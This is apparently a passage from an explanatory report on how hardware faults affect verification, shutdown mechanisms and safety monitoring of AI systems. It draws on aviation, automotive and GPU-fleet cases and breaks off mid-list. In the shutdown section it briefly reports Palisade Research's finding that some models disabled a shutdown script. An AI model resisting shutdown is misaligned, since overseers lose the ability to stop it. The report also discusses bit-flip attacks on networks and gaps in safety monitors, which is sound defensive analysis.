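A proof can cover faults if it specifies which ones may occur. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for networks whose parameters are 4-bit or 8-bit integers. The tool checks whether a property still holds if up to four bits flip in any one stored parameter. Zhang and colleagues were concerned with deliberate attacks, but a proof that covers every such flip also covers accidental ones.

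In one example, a 4-bit weight stores −1 as 1111. Flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool replaces the weight with ranges that contain all the possible values and calculates the resulting range of outputs. If every output in that range satisfies the property, no flip in that weight can break it. If some don't, the tool splits the ranges into smaller ones, and if that also fails, a slower method searches for an actual flip and input that break the property. It would find them in this example. For a certain input, the network scores its two answers at 0 and −0.14 and outputs the first, but flipping the weight's top bit raises the second score to 1, so the network outputs the second.

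Zhang and colleagues also tested networks trained for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They took 55 cases in which they had already proved that a network satisfied a property in the absence of faults, and checked each with up to one, two and four flipped bits. Of these 165 checks, 14 produced a proof and 18 ran out of time. In the other 133, the tool found that damage to a single parameter could break the property.

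A random flip would still be unlikely to break one of these properties, because the tool proved on average between 98.0 and 99.9 per cent of the parameters safe, depending on the property. However, one vulnerable parameter among thousands is enough to defeat a proof about all of them. Operators could use the results to give extra protection to the few parameters the tool did not prove safe.

The method works only for small networks so far. The largest that Zhang and colleagues checked completely had five hidden layers of 100 neurons each and about 130,000 parameters. The tool settled 306 of 360 checks on it within the time limit. The largest network in the study had about six million parameters, and they checked a sample of roughly 1,100 of them. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 54,000 times the size of the 130,000-parameter network.

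Verifying a network is much harder when two parameters can be damaged instead of one. A network with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 8.4 billion for the network with 130,000. Zhang and colleagues have not yet found an efficient way to group these pairs. They also leave floating-point networks, which include most large language models, for future work. They argue that a flipped exponent bit can almost always ruin such a network, so testing would be more practical than trying to prove it safe.

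*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why faults in many parameters make verification so difficult. If a weight *w* is fixed, the product *wa* depends on only one unknown, the input *a*. If *w* may also be wrong, the verifier must handle a product of two unknowns. Wurm studied the simplest possible networks, in which each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs. With fixed weights, the computing time for the usual verification problems grows moderately with network size. When many weights may be slightly wrong, however small the possible errors are, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

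This is a worst-case result, so some networks may be much easier to verify. Wurm also leaves open how hard the problem is when only one parameter can be wrong, the case BFAVerifier handles. He considers the result consistent with current practice, in which engineers protect stored weights with redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of proofs.

BFAVerifier has a more basic limitation for GPU fleets. It assumes that the arithmetic is correct and only the stored parameters can change, so its proofs would not have covered the defective computing circuits that Zheng and colleagues blame for silent corruption at ByteDance.

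Proofs about error detection can account for arithmetic errors, and they don't become harder as the model grows. Huang and Abraham's checksum theorem, for example, holds for a matrix product of any size. But it guarantees a correct repair only if at most one entry is wrong, so it still depends on an assumption about the hardware that a defective GPU can violate.

### Adding the risk of a fault to a proof

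When a proof doesn't cover faults, engineers can still combine it with a failure rate. Let V mean that the system violates the property during some period, and let F mean that an undetected hardware fault occurs during that period. Every violation happens either with such a fault or without one, so

P(V) = P(V without F) + P(V with F).

A violation together with a fault can't be more likely than the fault alone. Therefore

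P(violation) ≤ P(violation without a fault) + P(undetected fault).

If the proof is right and its other assumptions hold, the first term on the right is zero. For a server with eight GPUs that runs for 1,000 hours, the second can be estimated from the rate that Lei and colleagues found in training, one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours:

8 × 1,000 ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 0.0042.

The chance of a violation is then at most about 0.4 per cent, if the rate applies to this server and nothing detects the faults.

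This bound is loose because it treats every fault as a violation. Chai and colleagues injected 3,000 single faults into each language model to obtain their 200 silent errors, so no more than about 7 per cent of the faults silently changed the output. Most changes to the output would not break a particular safety property. If every fault flipped one of the two-weight network's 32 bits at random, only one in 32 would break "y is at most 1", and the bound would fall to about 0.013 per cent. For a large model, nobody can calculate the fraction of faults that would break a property by trying every fault.

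The average risk also describes few individual servers well. Google estimates that one chip in a thousand is defective, so about 0.8 per cent of servers with eight accelerators contain at least one defective chip. The median defective accelerator that Mitra and colleagues describe makes an error about every 1,100 hours. If its errors are independent, it has a 60 per cent chance of making at least one in 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.5 per cent, close to the estimate from ByteDance's data. But the risk is about 60 per cent for a server with such a chip and far below 0.4 per cent for one without.

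The true risk of a fault could also be higher than 0.4 per cent. ByteDance's count is a minimum, and it comes from training, while a verified system might run a different workload on older chips. The inequality holds whatever the rate is.

The bound is useless for a large fleet. A thousand such servers would have about four incidents in 1,000 hours, so at least one fault is almost certain and the upper bound on the probability of a violation is close to 1. The operator then needs evidence about how often faults lead to violations, or checks that catch faults before they do.

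Hardware faults matter most where the other risks are small. If a language model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 on healthy hardware, rare faults add little to the total risk. A verified property can have a close to zero chance of failing on healthy hardware, and most of the remaining risk may then come from hardware faults.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for proofs about how AI systems affect the physical world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human ability across all tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within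 that model. Such a proof could cover hardware faults if the world model included them at realistic rates.

The proposals also cover hardware. Examples include AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time, chips with a remote kill switch, and sensors that detect tampering and erase a machine's private keys. These examples mainly concern misuse and deliberate interference, but a random defect could also affect the sensor or the switch, so the proof would have to cover such defects.

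In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes verifying a program extracted from a neural network instead of verifying the network itself. In what Tegmark calls a toy example, an automated system studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The program was then proved correct for all numbers using a verification language. A small program would also be easier to protect against hardware faults, because operators could run it on three processors and compare the results. Tegmark also wants the law to forbid AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling drugs without them.

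In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical machines. His main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but this gave no guarantee against a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. If each failure had one cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent. The remaining failures had many causes besides faulty chips, so we can infer little about silent corruption from these figures.

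Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine's wires and transistors would have to match the design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors, and confirming this might mean taking it apart. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. Fleet data support the need for continuous inspection, because they show that many chips pass their first tests and become defective later.

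One respondent to Dickson's essay on the Alignment Forum accepts some of his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but calls the essay very uncharitable. The respondent says Dickson treats the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same and attacks a broader goal than the one they proposed. For example, Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies for years, whereas the proposal was to prove narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. The respondent doesn't answer Dickson's point about defective transistors, which also applies to narrow claims. Other supporters of the proposals concede that formal methods may be rare in practice because of real difficulties, but expect this to change as adversaries become more powerful and AI becomes better at mathematics.

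The objection about hardware is strongest against a promise of zero risk. It is weaker against a quantitative bound, which can include a term for hardware faults, like the 0.4 per cent calculated above. Dickson agrees that using formal models to roughly estimate failure rates would be much more reasonable, but he finds an estimate much less interesting than a guarantee when the danger is a deadly pathogen. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

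Chip designers already use proofs to verify parts of their designs, such as the circuits for division, and test larger designs by simulation. A proof can rule out a design bug that every copy of the chip would share. Running several copies and comparing their outputs would not expose such a bug, because they would all make the same error. But a proof about the design can't show that a particular chip has no physical defect, such as a weak wire, so operators still have to test their chips and check the chips' outputs.

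## Shutdown mechanisms under hardware faults

Operators want to be able to stop an AI system whatever its software is doing. The shutdown mechanism also depends on hardware, and a fault in that hardware can prevent a shutdown or trigger one that nobody requested.

### Willingness, software and power

People use the word "shutdown" for a model's trained willingness to stop, for software that ends a job across many machines, and for physically removing the power. These depend on different hardware:

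| Kind of shutdown | Hardware it depends on | Effect if that hardware fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained willingness to stop | The accelerators that run the model and the memory that holds its weights | A crash stops the model, while silent corruption leaves it running, possibly with altered behaviour |
| Software that ends the job | A control server, the network and the processor that manages each machine | Machines that miss the command keep running, unless they are set to stop when they lose contact |
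| Removal of power | Switches, relays, wiring and often a small controller | Depends on whether the switch needs power to open or to stay closed |

A model's compliance with shutdown is a trained safety property, so a corrupted weight could in principle change it, as it can change other trained behaviour. No published study appears to have measured this. Rubey and colleagues tested how a corrupted weight affected agents' resistance to hidden instructions and their harmful actions, but not their compliance with shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script meant to shut them down, but its experiments involved no hardware faults. Until someone tests shutdown compliance under hardware faults, operators have good reason to want a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

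In training, losing one machine tends to halt the whole job. Once a model is deployed, the shutdown command has to reach every copy. If a machine doesn't reply, the control server can't tell whether the machine has stopped or the network has failed. To avoid relying on a reply, engineers can give each machine a lease, which is permission to run for a short period, such as 60 seconds. If the control server or the network fails, the leases run out and the machines stop. Stopping then depends on each machine's clock and processor.

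A power cutoff can shut down accelerators even when they compute incorrectly. But some circuit breakers open only when current flows through a trip coil, so they stay closed if the coil loses its supply. An undervoltage release uses a coil to hold the breaker closed, so a loss of control power opens it. Neither design works if the breaker's contacts have welded together. The cutoff must also disconnect the data centre's batteries and generators.

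### Watchdog timers and fail-safe design

The undervoltage release is an example of fail-safe design, in which engineers choose a safe state and make the likely failures lead to it. In railway air brakes, an older example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

A program that hangs can't put itself into a safe state, so many control computers contain a watchdog timer. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* describes it as hardware that automatically resets the software unless the software regularly checks in. For example, a timer might count down from 100 milliseconds while a working program restarts the count every 10 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the processor or, in some designs, switches off the equipment the processor controls. When a program consists of several tasks, the check-in has to depend on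 all of them. Otherwise one working task can keep resetting the timer after the others have stopped.

A watchdog detects missing signals but does not check whether results are correct. A GPU that multiplies incorrectly can still send signals on time, so a watchdog would detect a hung training job but not most of the silent errors at ByteDance.

Fail-safe design also needs a safe state to fall back on. For a chatbot, stopping the program is usually safe, although some users may depend on the service. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its control system has to keep working after a fault.

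### The probability that a stop fails

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, classes a failure as dangerous if it would prevent a safety function from working and as safe if it wouldn't, though a safe failure may still trigger the function needlessly. A shutdown mechanism is rarely used, so a dangerous failure can stay hidden until somebody tests the mechanism or needs it. The standard's measure of this risk is the average probability of failure on demand.

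Suppose a single shutdown channel suffers hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every T hours and repair any fault at once. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λ*t*, as long as this is small. It rises steadily from 0 to λT, so its average over the interval is

λT/2.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), this gives

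10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044.

The channel would fail on about one demand in 230.

If a second channel can stop the system on its own and the two channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, so shutdown would fail on about one demand in 39,000.

Real channels also suffer common-cause failures, for example when a technician makes the same mistake on both. Engineers write β for the share of each channel's failures that disables both. The average probability of failure becomes

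βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3.

For β = 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00022 and the second is 0.00002, which add up to about 0.00024. Shared causes account for only one in 20 of each channel's failures but for about 90 per cent of the remaining risk. Other arrangements show where further effort pays off:

| Arrangement | Tests | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | yearly | 0.0044 |
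| Two independent channels | yearly | 0.000026 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | yearly | 0.00024 |
| Three channels, 5% shared by all | yearly | 0.00022 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | monthly | 0.000018 |

Adding a third channel barely reduces the risk, because failures shared by the channels disable it too. Monthly tests reduce the risk by a factor of 13 because they shorten how long any failure can stay hidden.

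IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels. The single channel falls in the range for level 2 (0.001 to 0.01), and the pair with shared failures falls in the range for level 3 (0.0001 to 0.001). To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers develop and check it, because the formula covers only random hardware failures, not design mistakes.

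The formula also assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault. If a yearly test finds only 90 per cent of them and the channel stays in service for ten years, the undetectable tenth alone adds

10⁻⁷ × 87,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044,

and the single channel's average probability of failure nearly doubles, to 0.0083. Vendor diagnostics find far less than 90 per cent of the defective GPUs that have already passed screening, so a shutdown channel that relied on a GPU would be hard to test well. A relay is much easier, because a test can show directly whether it cuts the power.

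### The Toyota throttle dispute

A central question in lawsuits against Toyota was how much redundant safeguards had in common. Starting with the 2002 model year, the company replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and a computer. After drivers complained that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronics.

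NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes several layers of protection. The pedal had two sensors. If one failed, a "limp home" mode limited the throttle opening to about 18 degrees. The computer cut the fuel if the engine exceeded 2,500 revolutions per minute while either sensor showed that the pedal was released. The computer also had a watchdog timer, second copies of critical values, and two processors that checked each other through regular signals. NASA listed error-correcting memory among the protections against particle strikes.

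NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested cars whose owners had complained. They found no proof that the electronics had caused large throttle openings and thought it unlikely, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, then US transportation secretary, was more categorical, telling reporters, according to IEEE Spectrum, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

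NASA did find one physical fault that linked two redundant parts. In a pedal from one of the cars, a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from a tin-plated surface, had connected the outputs of its two sensors. Tests with an equivalent connection showed that, after a restart, a driver who pressed the pedal slowly could reach full throttle without triggering the limp home mode. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes worked. NASA concluded that the car would need a second, very specific fault to accelerate without the driver's input, and it found no sign in warranty records that such faults were common.

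In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury became the first to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). The case concerned a 2007 crash that killed one woman and seriously injured another. Toyota had denied that its electronics were at fault and had won three earlier trials. According to Beasley Allen, a law firm that has sued Toyota over such accidents, the parties then settled for a confidential amount before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

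Michael Barr, the software engineer whose slides describe the watchdog, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs, and his team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months. He disputed some of the information NASA had relied on. According to Barr, the main processor's working memory had no error correction, although NASA had been told it did, and the program kept no second copy of the throttle command. Koopman, another of the plaintiffs' experts, points out that NASA's reports analysed the main processor's software but not the software in the separate monitor chip (Koopman, 2014).

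Barr's most important point for shutdown design is that one of the program's 24 tasks both calculated the throttle command and ran all five of the fail-safe modes NASA had identified, so the fail-safes stopped working if that task died. The monitor chip could still cut the engine, but only after the driver changed what they were doing with the brake. In the results Barr presents, the deaths of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected in at least one vehicle test, and only one task's death made the watchdog reset the computer.

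These tests show what the car did after a task died, but not whether a task died before the crash or whether a flipped bit was responsible. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The verdict therefore doesn't settle the cause of the accident. The evidence about the shared task is stronger because it comes from source code and vehicle tests, although one side in a lawsuit presented it. A β of 5 per cent would be far too low for safeguards that all stop when one task stops.

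### Qantas Flight 72

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an accident that redundant hardware did not prevent. An Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 had three units that each supplied flight data such as airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One unit began sending brief, wrong values and marked its air data as valid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

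The computers had a defence against wrong values from one unit. They normally used the average of the first two angles of attack, and they compared all three. If one of the first two differed too much from the others, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every kind of error. It failed when two wrong values came 1.2 seconds apart, because the computers accepted the next reading when the holding period ended. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had made an aircraft pitch down. Airbus has since redesigned the method.

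The faulty unit kept sending wrong values until it was shut down, and it worked normally after a restart. The ATSB found three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, or about 23 failures per billion hours (23 FIT), and two of them involved the same unit.

ATSB's investigators never found the trigger. They judged software bugs, electromagnetic interference and several other explanations unlikely, but had too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike was involved. Later accounts have been less careful. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, states that ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, although ATSB left that question open. The pilot and writer Albright also doubts the bit-flip explanation and thinks complicated software is a more probable cause.

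### The Airbus A320 recall

A similar but milder incident led to a much larger response in 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a copy of the US investigators' account, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The company later said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

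Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll, before the aircraft flew again. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order, warns that in the worst case an uncommanded movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. For most aircraft, the fix was to return to an earlier software version. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers might need the change, at three hours of work each.

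The Sun's role is doubtful. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) cites researchers at the University of Surrey who found that radiation levels were normal for the aircraft's altitude. SIDC agrees that there was no solar particle event that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. SIDC also reports that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the engineers having thought of every alternative. EASA calls a computer malfunction a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation.

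The software probably mattered whichever particle was involved. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted by Astronomy, says that a software update can hardly change how particles affect a chip, so the older version presumably keeps the resulting error from becoming serious. The US investigators also mention a concern about the computer's software design. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching from one of these computers to the other, according to the French investigators' preliminary notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. If that is confirmed, engineers will have to examine the switch between redundant computers as closely as the computers themselves.

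A particle strike affects one aircraft at a time, but a software version that handles the resulting error badly exposes every aircraft that uses it. Similarly, if shutdown software installed on every machine in a data centre handles such errors badly, all of those machines are exposed.

### Kill switches in AI chips

Each extra shutdown channel can also stop a system by mistake. If either of two channels can cut the power, needless stops occur twice as often as with one. Requiring two channels out of three to agree reduces needless stops, but the system then keeps running if two channels fail.

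Unwanted stops are part of a dispute about whether AI chips should contain mechanisms that can restrict or disable them. Some policy researchers want such mechanisms, mainly to enforce export controls. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences that a chip would have to renew. They argued that this would not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that many chips already had some of the necessary security features. These mechanisms appeal for AI safety because they could stop a chip without depending on the operator's software or goodwill.

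In an August 2025 blog post, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA days earlier over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and some US legislators wanted to require location verification in exported chips. Reber argued that kill switches and back doors create single points of failure and would help hackers and hostile governments. He distinguished these features from optional software that customers control, such as a service for finding or wiping a lost phone.

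Random faults support NVIDIA's argument about single points of failure somewhat, but only when they affect many chips at once. Suppose a lock wrongly stopped a chip at a rate of 100 FIT, or once in ten million hours. In the 21.2 million GPU-hours of Llama 3 training described earlier, it would have caused about two interruptions, compared with 419 from other causes. A failure in a shared licensing service could stop far more chips, and spare machines would not help if they used the same service.

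Engineers can choose whether a chip stops or keeps running when it can't renew its licence. A broken connection would cause an unwanted stop in the first case and disable the control in the second. Longer licence periods reduce unwanted stops but delay intended ones. A 30-day licence may suit export controls, but an operator who needs to stop a misbehaving system within seconds would need a different mechanism. The two sides disagree mainly about security and trust, and showing that random faults are rare would not resolve NVIDIA's objection that an attacker might gain control of the switch.

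### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers both shutdown and resilience to faults, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and, as appropriate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. A power switch alone may not satisfy this requirement if the system controls equipment that becomes dangerous when it loses power.

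Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The requirement is broad enough to cover hardware faults, but it doesn't name silent data corruption or set a maximum probability of failure. A developer could use IEC 61508's methods to support a claim of resilience, though the article doesn't require them.

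The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

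## Whether safety monitors notice faults, and whether faults disable them

An operator will stop a faulty AI system only after learning that something is wrong. Large deployments have several kinds of monitor, but most are designed to detect harmful use, poor answers or broken servers. A chip that miscalculates may not cause any of these in a form that the monitors can detect.

### What each monitor compares

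| Monitor | What it examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Health metrics | Crashes, response times, temperatures and reported memory errors | Normal ranges, or the figures for similar servers |
| Repeated test prompts | The model's answers to a fixed set of questions | Correct answers, or earlier scores |
| Output review by a classifier or a second model | Requests, answers and planned actions | A policy, which the reviewer learned from examples or reads in its instructions |
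| Activation probes | Numbers inside the model as it works | Patterns from earlier examples of harmful and harmless behaviour |
| Logs | Past requests, answers and actions, and the machines that handled them | Rules, other records or a user's complaint |

A probe is usually a very small classifier. It multiplies the model's internal values by its own weights, adds the products and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

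Whether a monitor detects a wrong answer depends on what it compares the answer with. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software error in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, that made a model add up a sandwich order to $100 instead of $29. A safety classifier should pass this answer, because no policy forbids a wrong sum. The server kept working, so its health metrics would have looked normal. Only a test question with a known answer, or a user who checked the sum, could have revealed the error. The same problem arises when a fault causes an agent to take a fluent, valid but wrong action, as in the cases that Rubey and colleagues describe.

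Health metrics work best for faults that crash programs. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI compared crashes across its data infrastructure and fixed an 18-year-old bug. But only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found in training at ByteDance caused a visible failure, so crash statistics would probably miss most faults in serving as well.

Test prompts can in principle reveal any loss of ability, but each copy of the model needs its own tests. Suppose healthy copies answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, a fault lowers one copy to 70 per cent, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 healthy copies. The test needs about 260 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of catching the faulty copy. If the fault lowers accuracy only to 79 per cent, the test needs about 25,000 questions, or 25 million for a fleet of 1,000 copies. Operators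 also can't rely on ordinary traffic routing to deliver the tests. If routing sends each of 260 questions to a random copy out of 1,000, there is a 77 per cent chance that the faulty copy receives none.

Comparing answers word by word would take far fewer questions if healthy copies always gave the same answers, but they don't.

### Why healthy chips give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The serving program usually picks the next token at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs at temperature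 zero.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarises Thinking Machines' September 2025 explanation of why the same prompt can produce different outputs. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The GPU's routines add up long sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch size, so the order of addition can vary, which can change the rounded result. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the program picks.

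Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them in batches of varying size. The answers to the same request usually began with hundreds of matching tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once a token differed, most answers diverged quickly. Even if rounding changed only one token in 1,000, about 40 per cent of 512-token answers would differ somewhere.

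An operator who compared live answers word for word would therefore get constant alarms from healthy GPUs. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Hardware Lies* argues that such an alarm is useless, and that exact comparison, which used to expose bad hardware, no longer works for language models.

This is largely right for live traffic but too pessimistic for tests. Gond and colleagues point out that most GPU routines add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. An operator can therefore take a copy out of service briefly, give it a fixed batch of prompts and compare the results bit for bit with those from a healthy machine of the same type. Some methods of combining results from several GPUs don't keep the order fixed, so engineers have to choose the settings carefully. The test finds only defects that its prompts trigger. The GPU at ByteDance that went wrong in one training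 run out of 50 would pass about 98 per cent of tests if it failed them at the same rate.

### The cost of identical answers

Engineers can also make live answers reproducible by using routines that add numbers in one fixed order whatever the batch size, though this prevents the GPU from choosing the fastest method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, another serving program. In one test with 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

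The deterministic mode took 34 per cent longer on average, compared with the 61.5 per cent that Thinking Machines reported for its own version. With a 34 per cent slowdown, a company that needs 1,000 GPUs for its traffic would need about 1,340. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option and likewise lists testing and validation among its uses.

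Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, so the same text took 2.2 times as long.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then replays them in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the replay picks a different token, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the replayed version. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The replay might also undo a one-off hardware error, although they didn't test this. The operator would still not learn about the fault, because the system would treat the mismatch as ordinary rounding.

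### Degraded answers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Three bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025 show how long degraded output can escape routine evaluation. All three were in software or configuration, so they are not evidence of faulty chips. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model.
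- The configuration error on TPU servers mentioned earlier corrupted the choice of tokens in three models, for between four and nine days.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September, with its impact growing from 29 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks didn't catch the problems right away, and that Anthropic identified them only after numerous user reports. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, which made the reports confusing.

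A single faulty chip would be harder to notice than the routing error. Even if it spoiled every answer from one in 1,000 copies of the model, it would affect only 1/160 as many requests as the routing error did at its peak. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them in more places. A software engineer quoted by InfoQ criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small part of a program against a known result. Running such tests on every machine would also check some of the hardware.

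These bugs were not unusual for serving software. Gu and colleagues collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. Among the 70 that were resolved, the most common symptom was a lower score on standard tests. One error cut a model's accuracy on a test by nearly 30 per cent, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. Gu and colleagues conclude that outputs alone give little indication of the cause.

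The tool, EKKA, compares a model's internal values in a suspect program with those in a trusted one. For each part of the model, it divides the suspect program's error by the trusted program's rounding error, measuring both against a high-precision calculation. If the rounding error is 0.01 and the suspect program is off by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, which is unremarkable. An error of 0.5 gives a ratio of 50. EKKA found the right cause at the first attempt in 80 per cent of test cases. It looks for software bugs, which appear on every machine that runs the same code in the same way. A hardware fault stays with one machine, so engineers can repeat a suspicious request on other machines to help tell the two apart.

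Logs are useful for the same reason. When users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex complained of declining quality in autumn 2025, the company's main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers changed the feedback tool so they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They also tested each type of hardware, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. Tibo reports no faulty chips, and the cause could have been ordinary differences between hardware types.

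The same records could point to a single bad machine. Suppose users make 500 unrelated complaints a week about 1,000 equally busy machines. Each machine would get one complaint every two weeks on average, and some machine would get six or more in a week by chance only about once in 70 weeks. But this method works only if users notice the errors and report them.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

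A more direct check is to recompute some answers on other hardware. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that allows for ordinary rounding differences:

1. The server records the prompt, the answer and the seed from which it derived its random choices.
2. A trusted machine reads the prompt and the finished answer in one pass and calculates the scores for every position. It follows the served text throughout, so one changed token doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison.
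3. The trusted machine applies the same random numbers and works out which token it would have chosen. If the server chose another, the machine records how far that token's total falls below its own choice.
4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range for healthy systems.

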